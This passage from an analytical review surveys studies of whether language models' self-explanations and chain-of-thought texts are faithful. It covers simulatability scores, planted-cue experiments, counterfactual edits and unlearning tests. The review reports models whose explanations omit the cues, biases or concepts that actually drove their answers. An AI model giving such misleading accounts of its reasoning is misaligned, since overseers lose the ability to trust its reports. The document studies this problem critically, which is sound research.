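Chen and colleagues scored explanations on precision and generality. Precision is the share of counterfactuals for which the observer's prediction matches the model's answer. Generality is one minus the average similarity between the counterfactuals that the explanation covers. An explanation about what all humans eat is more general than one about what Muslims eat because it covers more varied questions.

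Observers sometimes disagreed about which questions an explanation covered, such as whether a model's comparison of monkey and human lifespans showed how it would compare those of turtles and sharks. The researchers therefore told observers to predict an answer only if it followed logically from the explanation, using common sense, and dropped the other questions. For example, observers could predict the model's answer to whether pigs can use chopsticks from "Omnivores can use chopsticks" but not from "Omnivores can eat meat."

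Explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80% on yes-or-no questions. Reasoning written before the answer was not substantially more precise than explanations written afterwards. Precision also didn't correlate with plausibility, so training models to give explanations that people approve of might not make those explanations more predictive.

The measure can detect bad explanations. When the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. But they did not measure how well observers predicted the same answers without explanations, so the 80% precision doesn't show how much the explanations contributed. It is better evidence that models sometimes contradict their explanations, because the test kept only questions whose answers seemed to follow from the explanation. In about one in five of these, the model's answer differed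 from the one readers had inferred.

### Eighteen newer models

Mayne and colleagues added the missing baseline and tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They took 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven datasets. Six contain records about people, and the models had to predict heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, staff departures, income or the success of a bank's marketing. The seventh contains moral dilemmas about self-driving cars.

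For the six datasets of records, each counterfactual was another record that differed from the original in at most two features. The observers were five language models, and the researchers averaged their results. The table shows six of the 18 models.

| Model that explained itself | Observers right without explanations | Observers right with explanations | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
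| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

All 18 models had a positive gain, from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters. The gain rose steadily with size among the Qwen models but showed no clear trend among the commercial ones. More reasoning before the answer made little difference to the gain.

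For the Qwen models, observers learned more from the explanation in the reply than from the reasoning text. The reasoning text was more than five times as long on average, so the relevant parts may have been harder to find. A text can therefore score low because it presents its reasons poorly or because the reasons are false.

The gain varied widely between tasks, so a high average gives little assurance that explanations will help observers predict a model in a particular use. The gain was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, where six models' explanations made predictions worse. Gemma 3 12B had a gain of −30.4% on the dilemmas, although its average across all seven datasets was 33.7%.

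Observers also can't perfectly predict a model that sometimes gives different answers to the same question. To estimate this limit, the researchers put the counterfactuals to two models many times and calculated the gain for a hypothetical observer who knew each model's most likely answers. That gain would be 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were about 35%, so inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall.

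### Explanations written by another model

Observers might predict better with any sensible explanation of the original answer, even one that has nothing to do with the model's reasons. Without explanations, they often expected the model to change its answer when it didn't. One observer, gpt-oss-20b, made this mistake in 35% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, compared with 18% when it saw explanations. Reading an argument for the original answer might lead an observer to expect the model to keep it.

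To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The table shows the gain with the model's own explanations and the gain with the replacements. The last column is the second gain divided by the first.

| Model family | Own explanations | Another model's explanations | Share of the gain that remained (calculated) |
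|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

In every model family, observers predicted a model better from its own explanations than from another model's, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized her short time at the company, while Sonnet's emphasized her low salary and junior job given her age and degree. In the counterfactual, the employee had been there longer and had a higher degree. GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Sonnet didn't, as their explanations suggested. All five observers predicted both models' answers correctly when given each model's own explanation, and incorrectly when the explanations were swapped.

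The researchers conclude that models have privileged knowledge of themselves, which outsiders can't get from seeing the questions and the models' answers. The advantage of a model's own explanations is statistically clear, but the table shows that about nine-tenths of the gain remained when another model wrote the explanation. Explanations may mostly help by making the observer's predictions more consistent or reminding it of relevant facts. Or models that agree on an answer may often do so for similar reasons, in which case another model's explanation could also be roughly faithful. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

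A different test found no sign of privileged knowledge. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how changes to a prompt would affect one of them. Both received the same training data, so privileged knowledge should have given the model predicting itself an advantage. But neither model predicted itself better than the other model did. The researchers note that earlier studies of this kind have had conflicting results, and suggest that an advantage may appear only after more training when the tasks are this varied. The models only answered yes or no, so the result doesn't rule out a small advantage in written explanations.

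### Explanations that mislead every observer

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict the wrong answer after reading it. This happened for about 15% of the explanations from the smallest Qwen model and 6% to 9% of those from the commercial models they list.

Two of these explanations concern a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. It can continue into a barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to continue, explaining that the car should not actively redirect harm towards people outside it. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, both models chose to swerve and kill the four men, although the principle they had given still implied that the car should continue.

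This is good evidence that the stated principle did not determine both answers. It is weaker evidence of a stable preference for saving women, because the main experiment recorded only one answer per question, and asking again might have produced a different one.

The name "highly misleading" is also too strong for what is measured. The measure counts every case in which all five observers were wrong with the explanation, including any in which they would have been wrong without it. The percentages therefore show how often explanations failed to prevent a shared mistake, and the explanations caused an unknown share of those mistakes.

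In another example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000, and explained that this was mainly because she was an executive. It predicted that an otherwise identical Black woman who was divorced did not. The explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status, so it omitted at least one factor that affected the prediction, though the test can't show which because both changed at once. Across the income dataset, highly misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did. The researchers take this as a sign that models struggle to describe how they use the most relevant information, rather than as a sign that they hide social bias.

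### When people make the predictions

All the observers in that study were language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also tested people. They recruited 28 students who read English well and had at least some experience with language models. The students saw yes-or-no questions with GPT-4's answers, attributed to a "robot", and predicted its answers to follow-up questions. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote down how they reached each prediction.

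The follow-up questions came from seven sources. Three language models wrote their own, and the other four types changed the original question in a set way:

- A changed premise asks about an altered situation. For example, one follow-up asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace bowling pins if they had the same size, shape and weight.
- Added context supplies one or two facts relevant to the question.
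- A replaced term swaps the key term for a synonym or a broader term.
- A changed quantity word replaces, for instance, "all" with "some".

With explanations, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, while accuracy rose only from 0.614 to 0.634. Each row of the table except the last is based on 100 questions.

| Follow-up question | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Change |
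|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.54 | −0.02 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 0.46 | 0.47 | +0.01 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| Changed premise | 0.36 | 0.40 | +0.04 |
| Added context | 0.76 | 0.82 | +0.06 |
| Replaced term | 0.76 | 0.80 | +0.04 |
| Changed quantity word | 0.82 | 0.84 | +0.02 |
| All | 0.614 | 0.634 | +0.020 |

The paper's abstract claims that explanations "consistently improve" accuracy for both people and language models. The table doesn't support this for people, whose accuracy fell on one type of question and stayed the same on another. Elsewhere in the paper, Hong and Roth describe the improvements as "modest and uneven", which is more accurate.

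Even the overall improvement may be due to chance. It amounts to about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, and the paper reports neither a significance test nor the total number of predictions that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If we treat the predictions as independent, a net gain of 14 would be statistically significant only if that number were about 50 or less.

Another problem is that participants first made their predictions without explanations, then saw the same material again with explanations. By the second phase they had practised the task and thought about the questions, which could have raised their accuracy and confidence. But people who remembered their first predictions may have been reluctant to change them, which would have hidden some of the explanations' benefit. The study had no second group that saw the questions twice without explanations, so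 it could not measure the effect of repetition.

The instructions may also have confused some participants, because they described the explanation as the robot's reasoning for the follow-up question when it was about the original one. In the bowling example, the explanation is that Oscars have the wrong shape and weight, and it ends with the answer "no". A participant who thought this referred to the modified Oscars would have predicted "no" with great confidence.

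The students' notes suggest that they predicted well when the explanation stated a rule that applied directly to the follow-up question. One explanation mentioned a national programme of free and reduced-price school lunches, and a participant used this to predict the robot's answer about how many students are guaranteed lunch. An explanation helped less when the follow-up changed a condition it hadn't mentioned. Some explanations were misleading. One compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, which convinced a participant that the robot would call police work dangerous.

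Mindlin and colleagues' participants did learn to predict an income model better by questioning an explainer, but they had practised with feedback. Hong and Roth's participants had only one explanation and never found out whether their predictions were right.

### Can a language model stand in for the user?

Hong and Roth ran the same test with two LLM judges, and explanations seemed to help the judges far more than they helped people. Accuracy rose by about 0.31 on average for GPT-3.5-turbo, the weaker judge, and by about 0.15 for GPT-4.1, the stronger one.

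These figures are not comparable with the human ones. People had to answer yes or no even when they had no idea, and a blind guess is right about half the time. The judges could say they were unable to guess, which the researchers counted as wrong. The table shows the effect for GPT-3.5-turbo, with GPT-4's reasoning text as the explanation and follow-up questions written by GPT-3.5.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
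|---|---|---|
| Questions the judge was willing to answer | 44.2% | 77.2% |
| Correct among those it answered | 80.8% | 85.4% |
| Correct overall, counting the rest as wrong | 35.8% | 65.9% |
| Correct overall if it had flipped a coin for the rest (calculated) | 63.7% | 77.3% |

The reported improvement is 30 percentage points, but it shrinks to about 14 if the judge has to guess when unsure, as people did. Most of the reported improvement came from the judge answering more questions, since it was only slightly more accurate on those it answered. The same calculation for GPT-4.1 reduces an improvement of about 20 points to 10. Even 10 points is more than people gained, but the judges were also given many more questions than the 50 people received. Some of the published figures for the judges can't be right, because overall accuracy is higher than the share of questions answered.

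A direct comparison gives little reason to use LLM judges as substitutes for users. The LLM judge and the human participants made the same prediction only about 60% of the time, with and without explanations, compared with the 50% expected if both had guessed at random.

Chen and colleagues had found much better agreement on the same kind of question. GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.49 against 0.50). But their annotators had passed a qualification test and predicted only what followed from the explanation, while Hong and Roth's participants used whatever clues they liked. A language model may therefore substitute reasonably well for a person applying an explicit rule, but less well for an ordinary user guessing what a chatbot will say.

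How much explanations help also depends on which language model is the observer. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, the two strongest observers improved by about 5 percentage points with explanations, and the other three by 11 or 12. These two were already right more often without explanations, so they had less room to improve. The five observers broadly agreed on which models' explanations were more useful, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how much a user would gain. The researchers acknowledge that even more capable observers might extract more information from explanations or need them less.

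### Which questions to ask

How useful an explanation looks depends on the follow-up questions. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised people's accuracy by almost nothing on questions written by language models and by 2 to 6 percentage points on the other four types. Hong and Roth conclude that researchers should treat the choice of questions as part of the evaluation, and they regard the types with the largest gains as the most informative. But a researcher who picks questions because explanations help with them will overestimate how much explanations help in general.

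Mayne and colleagues object to several earlier ways of choosing counterfactuals. Tests that change one thing at a time can't show whether an explanation captures how several factors work together. Automatic edits can produce impossible cases, such as a breast cancer patient in her thirties who went through menopause after 40. If a new question is too different from the original, it tests the model's general knowledge rather than its explanation. For example, one model answered that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and explained that a hummingbird weighs two grams and a pea weighs one. To predict whether the model would answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, an observer would also need to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

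They solved this by using real records that differ in only one or two features. When they allowed more differences, the gain fell, as one would expect if an explanation mainly describes how the model treats similar cases. But this approach needs data in table form, and most chatbot conversations aren't in that form.

The researchers also tried their measure on written questions about social stereotypes. One question describes a professor and a truck driver raising money for a community centre, and asks which is incompetent. Another language model prepared the counterfactuals. The gain was 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% for each in the main study. The topic may be partly responsible for the smaller gains, since explanations also scored poorly on the moral dilemmas. Even so, the high scores for medical and financial records may not carry over to ordinary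 chat.

Karvonen and colleagues instead started with tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from logs of real conversations with ChatGPT. They collected 30 responses to each prompt and had a language model look for unexpected behaviour. For each case, a language model then tried 5 to 15 changes to the prompt and measured how often the behaviour still occurred.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a small program with a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, although the function returns a number from 2 to 11. The parameter names apparently caused the mistake, because it appeared in only one of 30 responses after the researchers' system renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

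The researchers turned cases like this into questions that asked an observer whether a certain change to the prompt would change the behaviour. The correct answer is yes if the change moved the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it moved the rate by at most 15. They discarded everything in between. Using rates makes the correct answers more reliable than comparing single responses would. However, the researchers also filtered out behaviour without a coherent cause, so the test cases are easier to explain than average.

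They also used the results of these investigations to train models to give open-ended explanations of their own behaviour. These explanations helped weak observers, so testing only weak observers would have made the explanations look successful. But the explanations misled strong observers, because they confidently named specific changes that would alter the behaviour, and these claims were often wrong.

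Narrow tests can also make a method look better than it is. Karvonen and colleagues cite work by Hase and Potts on a training method meant to make reasoning text more faithful. The method improved results by 35 percentage points on questions where the researchers had planted a hint, but by only 2 points on a more general set of questions.

### Whether good predictions mean a faithful explanation

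Even if every faithful explanation helps an observer predict the model, as Mayne and colleagues assume, an unfaithful one might help too.

Suppose a model predicts which employees will leave based only on their salary, but its explanation cites their seniority. Junior employees usually earn less, so an observer who believes the explanation will often predict the model correctly. Asking about a low-paid executive would expose the mistake, but Mayne and colleagues cite this combination as an example of an unrealistic counterfactual because it doesn't occur in the real data. Unrealistic questions can be better at separating the stated reason from a factor that usually accompanies it, while realistic ones show how useful an explanation is for the cases that users will meet.

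The experiment with swapped explanations addresses the general objection. If explanations helped only by sounding sensible, another model's explanations should help just as much, but swapping them in reduced the gain by 1.7 to 4.3 points. This supports the claim that self-explanations contain some information specific to the model, but only for that part of the gain. The rest could come from such information or from the explanations sounding sensible.

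They also point out that LIME and SHAP fit a simple model to predict a complicated model's behaviour near a given input. On this view, their test holds self-explanations to a standard that XAI already uses. This is a fair defence of the test as a measure of behaviour, but it doesn't show that the reasons in an explanation helped produce the answer.

Faithful explanations can also fail the test. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model's raw weights, which describe it perfectly but are no use to a person trying to predict it. They treat simulatability as the part of faithfulness that human readers can use. The test can't properly score an honest statement of uncertainty either. In one dilemma with equal numbers of deaths, GPT-5.2 said that it had chosen arbitrarily. To check this, researchers would have to ask the same question many times and see whether the answers varied. Mayne and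 colleagues suggest extending their method this way.

The other researchers don't claim that their explanations reflect what the model computed. Hong and Roth say that an explanation can make a model easier to predict even if it is a persuasive story made up afterwards. Karvonen and colleagues define an explanation as a claim about behaviour that experiments can test, and explicitly exclude claims about the model's internal computation.

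They also concede that predicting the effect of a changed prompt has no practical value in itself, since anyone with access to the model can make the change and see the result. They defend the test as practice for questions that nobody can check this way, such as whether a model behaved well only because it suspected it was being tested. If a method fails when the answer is known, there is little reason to trust it when the answer is unknown. Success is harder to interpret because the cases with known answers may differ from the ones that matter. For example, the models in Mayne and colleagues' study had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, and the researchers say it is still unknown whether faithfulness in such cases tells us anything about models that have such an incentive.

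## Tests that change the input or the reasoning and watch the answer

An explanation can help an observer predict what a model will do even if the reasons it gives didn't affect the model's answer. To test whether a stated reason affected the answer, researchers change it and see whether the answer changes too. They also change things the explanation didn't mention, and if the answer changes, the explanation left out something that mattered.

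Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, each briefly described, was better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations mentioned traits and skills 85% of the time and age 62% of the time, but never gender. When the researchers swapped only the genders, GPT-3.5 chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender. If age and skills had decided its answers, it would still have preferred the 26-year-old.

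These tests can miss a real reason or appear to find one that isn't there. Changing a real reason may make no difference if the other reasons are enough to produce the same answer, as with the loan applicant who builds up a credit history and is refused again. An answer can also change by chance from one run to the next. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that faithfulness tests should account for this variation instead of treating a single run as conclusive. The nursing example used 100 runs, but many studies compare one run with another.

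### Planted cues

The nursing question relied on a bias that GPT-3.5 already had. Researchers can also add their own cue to the prompt, such as a remark that an expert favours option C, and check whether the model switches to C without mentioning the expert. Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 and found that such cues swayed models' answers while the written reasoning gave other grounds.

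*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports the main results of a 2025 study in which Anthropic researchers tried six kinds of cue on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, two models that write long reasoning texts before answering. When a cue had changed the answer, Claude's reasoning text mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. When training increased a model's use of such cues, its reasoning text mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

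Young then repeated the experiment on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. For each question, the test had four steps:

1. The model answered the question without a cue.
2. It answered again with a cue that pointed to a wrong option.
3. If it switched to that option, Young counted the cue as having influenced it.
4. For these cases only, a language model judged whether the reasoning text acknowledged the cue.

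Five of the six cues were sentences or tags added to the question, and they influenced the answer 10,276 times. The reasoning text acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

These rates come from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning depended on the cue. Young also used another method, which accepted any text with certain phrases, such as "professor believes", and sent the rest to a panel of three other language models. The table compares the results.

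| Cue | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You gave this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| "A Stanford professor believes this answer" | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags that appear to contain the answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| "The automatic grader expects this answer" | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| "Someone got this answer through unauthorized access" | 79.4% | 88.4% |
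| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The professor cue has the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other. Reasoning that names the professor but argues for the answer on other grounds would pass the phrase check and might fail Sonnet's check. Young reports that automatic methods agreed on this cue barely more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.06). A study's headline rate depends heavily on whether it counts any mention of the cue or only mentions that present the cue as a reason.

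The wording of the cues also matters. Young found an acknowledgement rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice the 39% in Anthropic's study. He suggests that his cues were more explicit, that his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and that the model may have changed. These rates are therefore useful for comparing models within one study, but not across studies.

Where the acknowledgement appears also matters to chatbot users. A rough keyword count found words related to the cue in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final replies. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets this as models recognising the cue's influence and suppressing mention of it in the reply. A simpler explanation may be that the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and a reply that does so can be very short. Either way, people who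 saw only the reply would rarely have learned about the cue.

The text may also be more likely to mention a cue if the cue is harmful. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, solving 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones.

Planted cues are useful because researchers know what they added and can look for it in the reasoning text. But the result covers only that one artificial factor. Whether the text mentions the professor doesn't show whether it reports the other considerations accurately.

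### Inserted, removed and rewritten words

Another test inserts ordinary words instead of suspicious cues. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, applied it to 75 models. In one example, Qwen2.5-72B was given a description of an older man sweeping the ground while someone else entered a building, and asked whether this implied that the man was outdoors. It answered that the text didn't settle the question. After the researchers changed "the building" to "the greyish building", it answered that the man was outdoors, because he was sweeping the ground. The explanation didn't mention the building's colour, even though adding that word had changed the answer.

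I hesitate to call "greyish" the model's reason, since the word may only have led the model to read the scene differently. Still, nothing in the explanation suggests that such an irrelevant detail could reverse the answer.

The original version of this test, by Atanasova and colleagues in 2023, scores a model by how many of the inserted words that changed the answer are mentioned in its explanations. A model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole question in every explanation. To prevent this, Siegel and colleagues also count how often explanations mention inserted words that had no effect. They then correlate whether a word changed the answer with whether the explanation mentions it, so a model that always repeats the whole question gets no credit.

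The correlation has a weakness of its own, which a made-up example shows. Suppose a model's long explanations mention 80% of the words that changed the answer and 40% of those that didn't. For its short explanations, the figures are 40% and 10%. The better score depends on how many of the inserted words changed the answer:

| Words that changed the answer | Correlation, long explanations | Correlation, short explanations |
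|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 50 of 100 | 0.41 | 0.35 |

The explanations are equally informative in both rows, but the ranking reverses. When few insertions have an effect, as is usual, the correlation mainly penalises explanations for mentioning words that had no effect, which favours short explanations. On one dataset, only 1.4% of insertions changed the Qwen model's answer.

Siegel and colleagues therefore propose a score that doesn't depend on this proportion. They ask for explanations of different lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". For each length, they plot the share of influential words mentioned against the share of other words mentioned, then measure the area under the resulting curve. An area of 0.5 means the mentions carry no information about which words were influential, and an area of 1 means they separate influential words from the others perfectly.

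Random insertions also tend to produce strange sentences, so the researchers had a language model rate how natural each one sounded. They kept only the top 5%, because even the top 20% included many highly unnatural sentences.

Instead of adding words, researchers can remove the ones that a model calls important. For example, if a model rates the film review from an earlier section, "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy", as positive and names "best" as the decisive word, researchers delete that word and ask again in a new conversation. If the rating stays positive, the model didn't need "best". The word may still have influenced the first rating, because "unpredictable" might have been enough without it. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) use a version of this test that doesn't limit how many words a model may name. Siegel and colleagues point out that a model could therefore name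 every word, which would leave no text to rate.

Researchers can also ask the model to write the changed input. They might ask for a small edit that would make the review negative, and the model might write "the year's worst and most predictable comedy". They then give it this version in a new conversation and check whether it answers "negative". Success shows that the model correctly predicted its answer to the new review, but not which words decided its answer to the original. Almost any capable model could pass by making the review obviously negative, which requires knowledge of film reviews but not of its own reasons.

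### From words to concepts

People and chatbots usually explain decisions by referring to concepts, such as a candidate's age or a patient's symptoms, rather than single words. Matton and colleagues therefore test whether the concepts that influence a model's answers are the ones its explanations present as influential.

They first estimate each concept's effect on the answer by changing the concept while keeping the rest of the question the same. For the nursing question, one change is to swap the candidates' genders. The effect is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers to the changed question and the answers to the original, averaged over all the changes to that concept. This divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and it is zero if they are identical. In the nursing example, the older candidate's share rose from 26% to 70% and the younger one's fell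 from 74% to 30%, so the effect of gender would be

0.70 × ln(0.70 / 0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30 / 0.74) ≈ 0.42.

The second number is the effect that the explanations imply, measured as the share of explanations, for the original and changed questions, that present the concept as having influenced the answer. For gender, this share was zero. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between the two numbers across all its concepts. It is 1 if the explanations mention concepts in proportion to their effects, and negative if they tend to mention the concepts that mattered least.

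GPT-4o listed the concepts in each question, rewrote the question with a concept changed or removed, and judged which concepts each explanation presented as influential. The researchers collected 50 responses to every version of each question. Because 50 responses give only a rough estimate of a concept's effect, they used a statistical model that pools information across questions, on the assumption that similar concepts have effects of similar size.

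They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. One set of 30 questions tested for social bias. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man checks the oven temperature. The model is asked which man is generally incompetent, and "Undetermined" is an option. The table shows each concept's effect on the answer and the share of explanations that presented it as influential.

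| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: in explanations | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: in explanations | Claude: effect | Claude: in explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% | 0.03 | 55% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% | 0.03 | 10% |
| Faithfulness score | 0.72 | | −0.34 | | 0.45 | |

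GPT-4o's explanations always cited what the men were doing, which hardly affected its answer, and never cited their wealth, which affected it greatly. The plain correlation between GPT-4o's two columns is −0.50. The published score is closer to zero because the statistical model pulls each question's score towards those of the other questions. The other questions probably influence Claude's score even more, because none of the concepts had much effect on Claude's answer and there was little for its explanations to match. The plausible range for Claude's score runs from −0.18 to 1.00.

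Matton and colleagues found two kinds of omission that recurred across the questions:

- **Social bias.** When the researchers swapped the men's wealth, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to choose the man asking for help, who was now the rich one. Its explanations never gave wealth as a reason. This bias runs against the usual stereotype, but others in the data followed it.
- **Safety measures.** All three models nearly always answered "undetermined" to the original question, and the GPT models' explanations cited its ambiguity. Without the information about wealth, the question was just as ambiguous, yet both GPT models often chose the man asking for help. The researchers suggest that safety training had taught them to avoid choosing when a question mentions social identity.

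The researchers also used 30 questions from medical licensing exams. One is about the best long-term treatment for a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice and refuses food. Her mental state on arrival at the hospital had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations. It nearly always mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of further treatment, which had effects of 0.10 or less.

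The overall scores were as follows, with the range that has a 90% probability of containing the true value.

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

GPT-3.5, the oldest model, scored highest on both, but the ranges overlap so much that the order could easily be due to chance. A higher score also isn't necessarily better for users. GPT-3.5's explanations omitted social bias more often than GPT-4o's, which more often omitted safety measures. Matton and colleagues consider omitting bias potentially more harmful, so they recommend looking at what the explanations leave out as well as the score.

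The method depends on GPT-4o changing one concept without disturbing the others. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o sometimes made mistakes and that their method can't always handle correlated concepts. Edits can also produce impossible cases, as *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found with breast cancer records, and a model's answers about such cases may show little about how it answers about real patients.

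### Altering the reasoning text

If a model writes its reasoning before it answers, researchers can change the reasoning, keep the question the same, and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023 by cutting the reasoning short, adding mistakes to it or paraphrasing it. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

Suppose researchers ask a model whether a magnet will pick up a nail or a plastic spoon, and the model writes, "Nails contain iron." They change this to "Nails contain no iron" and let the model finish. If it now chooses the spoon, the answer depended on that step, but if it still chooses the nail, the step seems not to have affected the answer.

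Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, object to both conclusions. A model can ignore the false sentence and use what it learned about nails in training, so an unchanged answer doesn't show that iron was irrelevant. A changed answer may only mean that the model went along with the false sentence, even though it reached its original answer in another way. They draw on Parcalabescu and Frank's (2024) argument that such tests measure self-consistency, or whether a model's outputs fit together, rather than whether the text reflects the computation. The same objection applies to tests that delete words or have a model rewrite the question, since these also compare outputs.

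Tutek and colleagues instead try to remove the knowledge from the model itself:

1. The model writes its reasoning text, and the researchers split it into sentences.
2. For each sentence, they retrain a copy of the model so that the sentence's main words become less likely. They call this unlearning.
3. They ask the altered copy the same question, without letting it write any reasoning.
4. If unlearning at least one sentence changes the answer, they count the reasoning text as faithful.

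They also check that the retraining did no wider damage. The altered copies gave the same answers as before to an average of at least 94.8% of other questions from the same dataset, and their scores on a general knowledge exam fell by at most 0.3 points.

The researchers tested this method on four small models and four datasets, and compared it with adding mistakes to the text. The table shows how often each method changed the answer on science exam questions (ARC-Challenge) and on yes-or-no questions that require several facts (StrategyQA).

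| Model | Science: unlearning | Science: added mistake | Several facts: unlearning | Several facts: added mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 39.6% | 16.2% | 30.7% | 32.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.4% | 31.1% | 71.0% | 48.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 40.0% | 31.6% | 48.2% | 30.2% |
| Phi-3 mini | 39.1% | 27.6% | 22.2% | 49.7% |

Unlearning changed more answers than adding mistakes did in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Tutek and colleagues conclude that adding mistakes may underestimate how faithful reasoning texts are. They also treat their own figure as a lower limit, because the answer can stay the same if the unlearning fails or if the model can reach the answer another way.

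The figure could also be too high. Some sentences state the answer. In one of the paper's examples, unlearning such a sentence made the model's original answer less likely, which we would expect whether or not the reasoning before it was genuine. The test also covers only questions that the model answers the same way with and without a reasoning text, so the model didn't need the text to reach those answers. Finally, stronger unlearning went with more changed answers (a correlation of 0.935). The researchers interpret this as a sign of faithfulness, but stronger retraining would probably change more answers anyway.

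### When the tests disagree

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) applied several of these tests to the same reasoning texts. They first tested three small models with planted cues. When a cue changed the answer, at least 80% of the reasoning texts did not mention it, so they counted as unfaithful under the cue test.

They then replaced each of these texts with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings and 60% in one. Unlearning single sentences changed the answer for at least half of the eligible texts from Llama 3.2 3B. With Gemma 3 4B, the dots changed relatively many answers and unlearning relatively few. A text could therefore be unfaithful by one test and faithful by the other, and which test was easier to pass depended on the model.

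The tests measure different things, which explains much of the disagreement. Siegel and colleagues distinguish causal faithfulness, whether the answer depends on the reasoning text, from explanatory faithfulness, whether the text reflects how the model reached its decision. Replacing the text with dots tests causal faithfulness, while the cue test checks one part of explanatory faithfulness. For example, a professor's remark might lead a model to collect arguments for option C, and those arguments might then lead it to answer C. The text would pass the first test because the answer depended on the arguments, but fail the second because it omits the remark that led the model to argue for C.

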